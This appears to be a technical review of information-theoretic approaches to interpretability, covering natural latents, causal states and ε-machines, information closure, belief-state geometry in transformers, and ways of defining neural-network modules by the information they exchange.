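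The three parity bits also cause a problem for the decomposition itself. Suppose each bit is a source and the target is all three together, which contain 2 bits of information. A natural requirement is that two independent sources have no redundant information about themselves. Each source then provides 1 bit about the target that neither of the others provides alone. These contributions total 3 bits, more than the target contains, so some other term would have to be negative. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites several papers from 2025 and 2026 on similar inconsistencies and impossibility results.

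Parity matters in practice because neural networks compute it. For example, the tiny XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied output the parity of their inputs. Natural latents and condensation are good at finding information that many observables repeat, but they have no comparable way to handle information that only a combination of observables reveals.

### Does this describe how concepts are organised?

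*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compares ten mathematical frameworks by how naturally they support thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts. Information theory supports abstraction, communication and learning well, but Shani calls it "largely agnostic about the internal organization of conceptual representations". It can measure how much information a representation keeps, but doesn't specify how concepts relate or combine. Shani acknowledges that researchers could add this structure.

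Condensation adds some organisation. Its labels determine which observables each concept is about, and which concepts are more general than others. The hierarchical and single-latent models of the 36 points could contain the same information and predict equally well, but their scores are very different because they organise that information differently.

Kirchner argues that most interpretability work treats a concept as a direction in activation space without specifying what the concept is about. He tested his approach on small language models, including GPT-2 small, by extracting features from the activations at the end of short passages. He turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable, labelled it with the word positions it correlated with, and calculated how many bits the features saved compared with storing each word separately.

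On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the features from a sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. They also did better than the alternatives on the openings of children's stories. The main alternative was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. One of the autoencoder's features responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it was informative about all eight positions.

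Principal component analysis scored best on another task, in which the first of five random words was repeated after the list. The shared concept was which of 50 words came first. The sparse autoencoder used a separate feature for each of a few words, whereas principal component analysis divided all 50 into broad groups, which conveyed more information with the same number of features. Kirchner suggests that researchers could use the score to help choose a method for each part of a network. The result also depends on how one divides up the text. On random passages from the web, no method saved much, perhaps because word positions were the wrong observables.

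These experiments tested the score but not the theorem. Kirchner didn't check whether two sets of features with good scores contain the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would require. He suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing them.

Condensation explains less about how concepts combine. In one of Shani's examples, "horse" and "stripes" make "zebra" in a way that we can predict from the parts. Condensation requires each observable to be some function of the latents above it, but this function can be arbitrarily complicated. Demski notes that the theory counts only how much information is fetched, not how much computation is done with it. The 2023 objection about scrambled encodings therefore applies to condensation too.

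## When does a subsystem or a coarse description stand on its own?

Natural latents and condensation both start from a fixed collection of observables. If a system changes over time, we can also judge a description of it by how well it predicts. Suppose a forecaster replaces detailed weather reports with a record of which days were dry and which were wet. This is coarse-graining, because the new description has fewer states. The record stands on its own if we can predict future dry and wet days from it as well as from the detailed reports.

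### What a forecaster has to remember

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, groups histories by the futures they predict. Two histories belong to the same causal state if

P(future | first history) = P(future | second history)

for every possible future.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats the same cycle: a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. Someone who starts observing at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. Someone who sees "10" can't yet tell where they are in the cycle. In both cases, the next bit has a 50% chance of being 0. The two histories still belong to different causal states, because the bit after that is certain to be 0 following "01" but has only a 25% chance of being 0 following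 "10".

Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are the smallest sufficient summary of the past. The argument is short:

1. All histories in a causal state imply the same future. Once we know the state, the rest of the history tells us nothing more, so the state is sufficient.
2. Let R be any other sufficient summary. If two histories have the same value of R, they imply the same future, so they belong to the same causal state.
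3. The causal state is therefore a function of R, so R contains at least as much information.
4. If R is also as small as possible, R and the causal state determine each other. They are the same summary with different labels.

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine, which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes as a system's "unique optimal predictor of minimal size".

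A causal state is a mediator between the past and the future. It isn't always a redund, because the future may not be enough to determine which state the system was in. Step 2 also gives a translation guarantee. If Bob predicts the whole future of a process as well as its history allows, whatever he remembers must determine the causal state.

But causal states are usually too detailed to serve as concepts. The probabilities of possible continuations are rarely exactly the same for two different long texts, so nearly every long text would have its own causal state. To get something simpler, we have to predict only part of the future, such as whether each day is dry or wet.

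### A chain that reduces, and one that doesn't

Suppose the weather has four states and follows a Markov chain, with these probabilities for tomorrow:

| Today | Sunny | Cloudy | Drizzle | Downpour | Wet in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cloudy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drizzle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Downpour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

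The four rows all differ, but the chance of a wet day tomorrow depends only on whether today is dry or wet, so we can replace the four states with two and still have an exact Markov chain. A chain is strongly lumpable into groups if, within each group, every state has the same total probability of moving to any given group.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use a more general condition called information closure. If X is the detailed process and Z is the coarse one, Z is informationally closed when

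I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

We now raise the chance of a downpour after a cloudy day from 20% to 60%, and lower the chances of sun and cloud to 20% each. The chance of rain after a sunny day is still 20%. In the long run, half of all days are dry, and half of those are cloudy. A forecaster who knows only that today is dry gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether tomorrow will be wet or dry. On wet days, the uncertainty is also 0.971 bits. A forecaster who sees the full weather has the same uncertainty on cloudy and wet days but only 0.722 bits on sunny days, for an average of 0.909 bits.

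| Chain | What dry or wet today tells us about tomorrow | What the full weather tells us | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.113 bits | 0.113 bits | 0 |
| After the change | 0.029 bits | 0.091 bits | 0.062 bits |

The coarse description now loses about two thirds of the available information. A longer record of dry and wet days wouldn't help, because a dry day is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy whatever came before it.

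### Causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues compare a self-contained description to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the electrons in the transistors. To make this precise, they group histories of the coarse process by the coarse future each one predicts, which gives the usual ε-machine. They also group detailed histories by the coarse future each one predicts, and call the result the υ-machine. The coarse process is causally closed if the states of the two machines match one to one.

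In the original weather, both machines have two states, dry and wet. After the change, the υ-machine has three, because sunny and cloudy days have different consequences for tomorrow. An intervention that makes today "dry" then has no definite effect until we say which kind of dry day it produces. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure and information closure are equivalent, but add that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if we observe the whole detailed system. This restriction is serious in biology, but less so for an artificial network, where researchers can read every activation.

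Computational closure is a weaker condition, which requires the causal states of the coarse process to be a coarse-graining of the causal states of the detailed one. When each coarse state depends only on the current detailed state, information closure implies computational closure, but the changed weather is a counterexample to the reverse. The record of dry and wet days is still a two-state Markov chain in the long run, and we can read its state from the full weather, so it has computational closure without information closure. Keeping the Markov property in this way is called weak lumpability, and it depends on how the chain starts. If we know that the first day is sunny, the chance of rain on the second is 20% instead of 40%.

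A further change breaks computational closure too, and shows that a description with fewer states can make prediction harder. Suppose the sky never switches between sunny and cloudy during a dry spell. The longer the spell lasts, the more likely it is that the sky is sunny, so the forecast chance of rain falls from 40% on the first dry day to 33% on the second and 28% on the third. Someone with only the coarse record now has to count the days since it last rained, which takes infinitely many causal states, while someone who sees the full weather needs only today's.

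A system can have several self-contained descriptions. There are 15 ways to group the four weather states, and the original chain is strongly lumpable under four of them: all four states separate, only the two kinds of wet day merged, the states grouped into dry and wet, and all four states in one group. Each of these is a coarse-graining of the one before. Rosas and colleagues show that closed descriptions always form a hierarchy, which can branch. They connect computational closure to renormalisation, since coarse-graining the theory of one level gives the theory of the coarser level above it.

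But closure alone is too easy to satisfy. If the weather report included a daily coin toss, the sequence of tosses would be informationally closed, because nothing in the report predicts it. Two perfect copies of one process would also count as two separate closed descriptions. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare ε-machines instead of coarse-grainings. The coin toss has a machine with only one state, the same as a constant, and the two copies have the same machine. *Emergence* (2025), a survey across several sciences, questions how any of these closures relates to novelty, which many consider the mark of emergence.

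Rosas and colleagues apply their theory to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. It has n neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and stores m patterns in the strengths of its connections. The input to neuron j is

h_j = Σ p_j^μ Z^μ,

where the sum runs over the stored patterns μ, p_j^μ is neuron j's value in pattern μ, and Z^μ measures how closely the network's current activity matches that pattern. The next state depends on the current one only through the m values Z^μ, so these values are informationally closed. With a thousand neurons and five patterns, we could follow the process of recall with just five numbers.

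Each of these numbers measures activity along a direction, so the correct variables for this network are provably directions rather than single neurons. But we can prove this only because the connections were built from the patterns using a known formula. For a trained network, we would have to find the closed variables ourselves. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to using their theory on large systems is estimating the ε-machines from data.

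### Boundaries in space

We can also ask whether part of a system, such as a cell in its surroundings, stands on its own. The usual tool is the Markov blanket, a boundary such that the inside is independent of the outside given the variables on the boundary. The Telephone theorem requires this kind of boundary. In a Bayes net, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents always form a blanket around it.

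The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of living things. Bruineberg and colleagues objected in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that a blanket belongs to a model and needn't mark a real boundary. For example, if our model of the two noisy copies of a coin toss includes the toss S, then S is the blanket around the first copy. If the model leaves S out, the blanket is the second copy, even though the copies themselves are the same. Blankets are also too easy to find, since every set of variables in a Bayes net has one, even a random handful of molecules in a gas.

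A related theorem suggests that dividing a system into interacting parts is just as easy. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any joint process with two streams of data could have come from two agents that respond to each other. Being able to describe a system as an agent and its environment is therefore no evidence that it really divides that way. We need another reason to prefer one division, such as simpler prediction.

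Krakauer and colleagues look for boundaries by following information through time. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), they treat individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. Let S_t be the state of a candidate individual and E_t the state of its environment. We can split the information that predicts the candidate's next state into two parts:

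I(S_{t+1}; S_t, E_t) = I(S_{t+1}; S_t) + I(S_{t+1}; E_t | S_t).

The first term measures the information in the candidate's own state, and the second measures what the environment adds. If the second term is zero, the candidate stands on its own for at least one step.

A large first term doesn't mean that the candidate carries the information itself. A thermometer's reading predicts its next reading, but mostly because the room stays at the same temperature. If we already know the room's temperature, the old reading adds almost nothing. The first term can also be zero even when the candidate does carry information. Suppose a switch changes position whenever a fair coin lands heads. Its current position alone doesn't help us predict its next one, but the current position and the coin flip together determine it. This is the parity problem again, so we can get different individuals depending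 on whether we condition on the environment.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that two exact copies of an object have the same content, so no information-theoretic property of their contents can tell them apart. This matters if we want to count individuals, but not if we assess one candidate at a time. The paper studies patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules and have no built-in boundaries such as membranes. It separates individuals by the information they share under interventions. Intuitively, two copies are separate if we can disturb one without affecting the other.

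### Belief states inside transformers

If every optimal predictor must keep track of the causal state, we should be able to find that state inside a network that predicts well. Shai and colleagues tested this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

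They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol, or token, at each step. Someone who knows the model but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. When a token x arrives, they update it by

new belief in s′ ∝ Σ (old belief in s) · P(emit x and move to s′ | s),

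where the sum runs over the hidden states s. The belief state is sufficient for predicting the future. If the model has no redundant hidden states, different belief states also predict different futures, so each one corresponds to a causal state.

The first model, Mess3, had three hidden states and three tokens. We can draw a belief about three states as a point in a triangle, and the belief states of Mess3 form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and recovered the fractal. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

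This isn't yet evidence that the network tracks more than it needs for the next token. In Mess3, anyone who knows the probabilities of the next token can calculate the belief state from them. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. No single layer represented these belief states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.)

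Natural latents and condensation had trouble with parity, but causal states can handle it because they group whole histories, so a state can record the XOR of the last two bits.

Theory doesn't require the belief state to appear in this linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They didn't find the mechanism that updates the beliefs, and their processes had at most five hidden states. For natural language, they expect the full belief state to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to predict their own next hidden state, to encourage them to learn belief states.

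### Beliefs that split into parts

We can compress a belief state by dividing it into separate beliefs about independent parts of the world. A belief about two sources with three states each has nine probabilities, eight of which can vary freely. If the sources are independent, we need only two numbers for each source, or four in total. The beliefs stay independent as long as each new token updates them separately.

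In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, a transformer learned to predict five such sources at once. Each token combined the outputs of all five into one of 432 symbols, and nothing in the data marked the parts of a symbol. A joint belief about all five sources would vary in 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs would need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The network also represented the sources in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but a network with 480 gave similar results.

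Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five sources now depend on one another, and keeping them separate loses information. The transformers still began by compressing their activations to about 10 dimensions, and with heavy noise they expanded them only later in training. This is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it suggests that these networks tend to divide the world into parts even when this makes their predictions worse. The tendency may depend on the architecture, though, since in two older types of network the match with the separate beliefs became less clear as the networks grew.

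Ehrlich and colleagues extended this to agents that influence each other. They trained a transformer on the joint behaviour of two agents and recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct values for the new belief, although some other processes were harder to steer. With five agents, a joint belief would have needed about 11 times as many dimensions as the network used.

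They also found a real example of the problem with the dry spells. When they hid one agent's actions from the data, the ideal belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the remaining data no longer allowed separate updates. The trained networks needed 27 dimensions on average instead of 16. Someone who analyses a network with too coarse a description of its data could therefore miss a simple structure. Ehrlich and colleagues also warn that counting dimensions in this way can't detect features stored in superposition.

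### From toy sequences to natural language

All these networks were small and trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source language models on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They gave the language models only long strings of the letters F, Q and V, with no further training. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, the best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for the correct belief states.

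These high values are partly misleading. For three of the four families of hidden Markov models, a regression could recover belief states surprisingly well even when the language models read sequences with only very short-range patterns. The stronger evidence is that the fit was better on the real sequences for most of the models tested, by amounts that followed the theory. When Balcells and colleagues inserted new belief states into the activations, the predictions shifted to match them, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. It's still unclear whether the language models use the extra information in a belief state to predict anything beyond the next token.

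Nobody knows the true hidden states of ordinary language, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a known hidden variable to generated text. A language model wrote the text while one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions shifted its activations at each token. The active direction usually stayed the same but sometimes moved to a neighbour on a ring. A second, smaller model learned from this text alone. Predicting the ideal beliefs about which direction was active from this model's best layer gave an R² of 0.49.

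A control model gave 0.41, even though the directions in its training text jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the fit therefore came from distinguishing the eight directions, and little from representing how they followed one another. The average activations for the eight states were more informative. Jerpelea fitted a circle to them in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order gave the best fit, but it did not stand out for the control model.

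Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for naturally occurring belief states in Gemma-2-9B. He grouped the model's sparse-autoencoder features into clusters and picked out 13 whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. If a cluster represents a belief, the position of its activity within the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three clusters of randomly grouped features did.

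The most promising cluster seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. When Levinson pushed the activations towards one corner of this cluster's triangle, the text changed to match 42% of the time, but one of the random clusters reached 36%. The most promising cluster also passed the prediction test only near its corners. It failed in the interior, where the model would be unsure between the three options and a belief state should be most useful.

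## How can a network's modules be defined by the information they exchange?

When a transformer represents separate beliefs about five independent sources, we might expect a separate part of the network to compute the beliefs about each source. These parts would be modules if they exchanged little information with one another. Instead of measuring information, most researchers who look for modules start from the weights, which are much easier to work with.

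### Clusters of connections

We can treat a network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose links are as strong as the absolute values of the weights. Network scientists often judge a division of a graph into modules by its Q score:

Q = Σ (e_k − a_k²).

The sum runs over the modules. e_k is the share of total link strength inside module k, and a_k is the share of all link ends in that module. If we placed links at random, both ends would land in module k with probability a_k², so Q measures how much more the modules connect internally than expected by chance.

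The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up the fraction of each module's link strength that leads outside:

n-cut = Σ (strength of links leaving module k) / (strength of all link ends in module k).

A modular network has a high Q and a low n-cut. For example, take two equal modules in which every neuron connects to all the neurons in its own module, and a fraction p of the possible links between the modules exist. Then Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)) and the n-cut is 2p/(1 + p). With no links between the modules (p = 0), Q is 0.5 and the n-cut is 0. With p = 0.1 they are about 0.41 and 0.18, and with every possible link (p = 1) they are 0 and 1.

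In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used the n-cut to look for 12 clusters in image classifiers. Any uneven set of weights gives some clusters, so they compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout (switching off random neurons during training) or pruning (removing weak links) typically had a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

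They also trained networks on images of two digits side by side. Some networks had to add two unrelated digits, which should encourage them to process each half separately. Others saw two digits of the same class and only had to name that class. The adding networks stood out more from their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was no lower than the others'. This is weak evidence that the clusters reflect separate computations.

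Link strengths can be a poor guide to what a network does. A typical neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input plus a constant, called its bias, is positive. If the bias is negative enough, the neuron outputs zero for every input in the data and is called dead. Filan and colleagues' graph omits biases, so a dead neuron can have strong links in and out that have no effect. Links between active neurons can also cancel out if one neuron sends another the same signal along two routes with opposite signs.

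The graph can also miss relationships, because two neurons in the same layer have no link between them even if they always respond together. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore tried linking neurons by the correlation of their activations as well as by weights. They then removed each cluster and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer.

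Both methods produced a larger number of highly important clusters than chance would, though the average cluster wasn't always more important than a random group. Neurons in the same cluster tended to respond to the same visual features, but not to the same image classes. So the clusters seem related to function, even those found from the weights alone.

### Why ordinary mutual information gives the wrong answer

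The project *Selection Theorems* began at the AI Safety Camp in 2022, mentored by John Wentworth. Its members wanted to know what makes learned systems modular and decided that a good definition of modularity had to measure information flow. A link may carry a number with many digits, but a neuron that reacts only to whether the number is positive receives at most 1 bit. If the number is positive 90% of the time, the neuron receives 0.47 bits.

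The mutual information between two modules, I(B;C), does not reliably measure the information that B sends to C, because it can be high when both depend on the same input. Suppose a network uses one module to count the ducks in an image and another to count the shadows, with no connection between them. Ducks cast shadows, so the counts are correlated and the modules have high mutual information. Similarly, the copies made by the two people who recorded the coin toss shared 0.32 bits, although neither person saw the other's.

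The problem is common in neural networks because many parts of a network retain a lot of information about its input. If we can nearly reconstruct an input image from the activations of either of two modules, the modules share nearly all the information in the image, whether or not they communicate.

Conditioning on the common input A, to remove its effect, gives I(B;C|A). In an ordinary network this is zero however much the modules communicate, because the input determines every activation. That seems wrong, because if someone tells you the prime factors of a twelve-digit number, you learn something useful even though the number already determines them.

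The 2022 group proposed to create the missing uncertainty by intervening on B. First, run the network normally and record how often B and C take each value. Then run it again, but set B to values drawn from its usual distribution, regardless of the input. The information that B sends to C is

Σ P(b) · P(c|do(B=b)) · log2 [P(c|do(B=b)) / P(c)],

where the sum runs over all values b and c. Apart from the do-operator, this is the usual formula for mutual information. One way to carry out the intervention is to copy B's activations from a run on another randomly chosen input.

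### Three tests with parity

Suppose the input A is a whole number that is odd half the time, and B computes A's parity, which is 1 if A is odd and 0 if it's even. C also outputs the parity of A. It could copy the answer from B, or it could recompute it from A without using B.

In both cases B and C always agree, so they share 1 bit. Intervening on B distinguishes the two cases. If C reads B, then setting B to 1 always makes C equal to 1, which happens half the time without the intervention. Each value of B therefore contributes ½ · log2(1/½) = ½ bit, for a total of 1 bit. If C recomputes the parity, then setting B makes no difference to C, so every logarithm is zero and B sends 0 bits to C.

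Now let C be the XOR of B and the parity of A. C is an error detector that outputs 1 only if B differs from the parity of A. Normally B always matches the parity, so P(C=1) = 0. But when we set B at random, C equals 1 half the time. The formula then contains ½ · log2(½/0), which is infinite.

The formula goes wrong because it divides by C's normal distribution when the intervention has changed how C behaves. Its result can be wrong even when it is finite. If B gets the parity wrong on 1% of inputs, then C is normally 1 on 1% of inputs, and the formula gives about 2.3 bits, even though B is a single bit and can't send more than 1 bit.

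We can prevent this by replacing P(c) with the distribution of C during the intervention. The result is then a true mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of B. For the error detector, though, it is zero. C is 1 half the time whichever value we give B, because A is random and hides B's effect. We also have to hold the input fixed:

Σ P(a) · P(b) · P(c|a, do(B=b)) · log2 [P(c|a, do(B=b)) / P*(c|a)].

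Here P*(c|a) is the distribution of C when the input is a and B varies at random. Conditioning on A no longer removes all the uncertainty, because B now varies independently of A. In a deterministic network, this quantity is the average entropy of C when we fix the input and vary B.

| What C computes | Mutual information, I(B;C) | Given the input, I(B;C\|A) | 2022 formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
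| Reads B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Recomputes the parity from A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of B and the parity of A | 0 | 0 | infinite | 1 bit |

It's debatable whether 1 bit is the right answer in the last row. C depends on B, and an engineer would need to know that to predict what would happen if B failed. But C never changes when the network runs normally, so someone describing how the network usually works could reasonably say that C receives nothing. The intervention puts the network in a state that its inputs never produce, with an odd number at the input and "even" in B.

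In this proposal, the 2022 group was least certain about which values to give B and how often. They had no proof that their formula was right and had checked it only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses.

### From a measure to a set of modules

To find modules, we also have to decide which neurons to intervene on together. Suppose B1, B2 and B3 are identical and C outputs their majority value. If we change only one of them, C stays the same, so each neuron seems to send nothing to C. If we change all three together, C changes too. We therefore can't safely add up the information that individual neurons send, and we have to intervene on a whole candidate module at once.

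The group suggested trying every division of the network into two parts and measuring how much information the parts exchange. After some correction for very small parts, which naturally send little, the division with the least exchange would give the modules. The network's modularity score would be the average exchange over all divisions divided by this minimum.

There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide n neurons into two parts. For 20 neurons this is about half a million, and for 100 neurons it is about 6 × 10^29. The group proposed to estimate the average from a sample of divisions and to search for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, perhaps guided by a measure that is faster to compute, such as Q. Even maximising Q exactly is NP-complete, so researchers who use Q generally search approximately. It is also unclear how many modules to look for.

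Measuring the information is difficult too. The group planned to sort each neuron's activations into about ten bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs. But a module of ten neurons has ten billion possible combinations, so nearly every input in an ordinary dataset could produce a different one.

The choice of bins also affects the answer, because with perfect precision, a negligible link in a deterministic network carries as much information as a strong one. If C receives B multiplied by a millionth, we can still recover B exactly by multiplying C by a million.

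Adding noise solves this problem. If B is Gaussian with variance 1, and C receives wB plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, then B and C share ½ log2(1 + 100w²) bits. This is 3.3 bits for w = 1 but only 0.007 bits for w = 0.01. Someone still has to choose how much noise to add, which means choosing how precisely to describe the network.

The group later doubted whether modules should be groups of neurons. Suppose a network tracks two unrelated quantities, x and y, and one neuron holds x + y while another holds x − y. Both neurons mix the two quantities, so no grouping of neurons separates them, but x and y each have their own direction in activation space. The group considered defining modules as sets of directions instead, which would make the search even larger. Another approach is to split the weights into simple components that add up to the whole network.

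### Do separate modules do separate jobs?

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether modular connections lead to separate functions. Each of their networks was recurrent, meaning it processed its input over several time steps, and had two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise.

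A module could do its part by recognising its own digit and receiving just 1 bit from the other module, the parity of the other digit. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a classifier to read each digit from one module's activity, removed a module to see which digit the network could no longer recognise, and changed one digit at a time to see which module's activity changed.

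All three measures remained low even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. A possible explanation, based on the formula for Q, is that modules can still exchange a lot of information when Q is high. Q = 0.4 corresponds to p = 11%, or about 69 links in each direction. Identifying a digit takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, which 69 links can easily carry. A network with a single link in each direction has a Q of 0.498. So an increase of only 0.1 in Q can reduce the links between modules from enough to share all their information about the digits to almost none.

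Specialisation also depended on the data and the size of the modules. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because the digit one module saw then usually predicted the other's. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits on its own. The amount of specialisation also varied across time steps, which is a problem for any definition that assigns each module one fixed function.

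In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) asked whether different ideas of function lead to the same modules. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, discarded 21 that performed poorly, and clustered the 64 neurons in each hidden layer by similarity.

Two neurons are similar upstream if they respond to inputs in the same way, and similar downstream if they affect the output in the same way. For example, two neurons that detect the same stroke would be similar upstream but not downstream if one raises the network's score for "7" while the other lowers its score for "0". Two neurons that detect different ways of writing a 7, and both raise the score for "7", would be similar downstream but not upstream.

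Lange and colleagues used eight measures of similarity between neurons, four upstream and four downstream. The upstream measures mostly agreed about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. Agreement among the upstream measures emerged only with training, whereas much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks.

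Mutual information between activations is an upstream measure, because it depends only on how neurons respond to the data. Interventional information is closer to a downstream measure, because it depends on what happens after we change a neuron. Researchers may therefore find different modules depending on which measure they use, even if they make no mistakes.

Dropout raised Q more than any other change Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to make networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons. The networks had learned groups of near-identical neurons, probably because a copy can stand in for a neuron that dropout has switched off. They note that this redundancy has little to do with what people normally mean by a module, and suggest that it could also explain why dropout made the networks in Filan and colleagues' study more clusterable.

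More recent work has refined these measures but still relies on weights and correlations. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) studies networks trained by reinforcement learning. It scores a module's isolation as the share of its link strength that stays inside it, and checks whether modules found from the weights match those found from correlated activations. A match makes it less likely that a module is an accidental cluster. But if one module tracks ducks and another tracks shadows, their activations will be correlated even if the modules are unconnected, so the two methods could disagree even though the weights gave the right modules.

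### What makes modules form?

The 2022 group hoped to connect modules with the natural abstraction hypothesis. If parts of the world affect one another only through low-dimensional summaries, one part can change while the others stay the same. A network with a module for each part would then need to change only one module, so a changing environment might favour modular networks.

The 2022 group first tried to reproduce a well-known 2005 experiment in which Kashtan and Alon used simulated evolution to train tiny networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel image. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the original networks reportedly evolved a separate module for each side. The 2022 group's networks stayed non-modular under a wide range of settings, though the group used a simpler selection method than the original.

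They suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour networks tuned to that switch, which needn't be modular. A 2013 experiment on the same task had produced modular networks by penalising connections while the goal stayed fixed. Those networks adapted faster when the goal then changed, so modularity may help networks adapt to new goals even if changing goals doesn't produce it.

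*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) proves exactly when modular neurons minimize the total squared activity and squared weights of a simple linear network. The network has to store several quantities, called sources, in neurons whose activity can't be negative, and then recover them perfectly. A neuron is modular if it depends on only one source.

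Suppose two uncorrelated sources, s1 and s2, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. We can store them in a mixed neuron or in two modular ones:

- The mixed neuron has activity s1 + s2 + b.
- The modular neurons have activities s1 + b1 and s2 + b2.

The constants have to be large enough to keep the activity from going negative, so b1 = b2 = 1. When we average the squared activity, the source terms are the same for the modular and mixed neurons, and only the constants differ. They add b1² + b2² = 2 for the modular neurons and b² for the mixed neuron.

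If s1 and s2 are sometimes both −1, then b has to be 2 and the mixed neuron's penalty is 4, which is higher than that of modular neurons. But if s1 + s2 never falls below −1.2, then b can be 1.2 and the mixed neuron's penalty is only 1.44. The general theorem covers any number of sources and accounts for correlations. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best representation from modular to mixed.

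Whether neurons become modular therefore depends mostly on whether extreme values of the sources can occur together. Statistical dependence between the sources, measured in bits, did not predict which datasets led to modular neurons. The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, for which there is no proof. In one task, a network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Removing the corners of the data, where both quantities take extreme values, made neurons mix the two quantities much more than adding correlations that created the same mutual information but kept every corner.

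Dorrell and colleagues measured how much a neuron encodes each source by the mutual information between the two, given all the other sources. Conditioning on the other sources works because they don't determine the remaining one, whereas the full input determines everything, so conditioning on it would leave no information to measure. But the researcher has to know all the sources. In a simulation with three objects whose positions were correlated, each neuron tracked the position of one object. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons tracking the third encoded a mixture of those two.

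The theorem assumes perfect recovery of the sources, which is why one rare data point can matter so much. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the networks ignored very unlikely points.

*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) creates modules by training recurrent networks to minimise mutual information. However, it scores the resulting modularity with Q, which it calculates once from the correlations between neurons and once from the weights.

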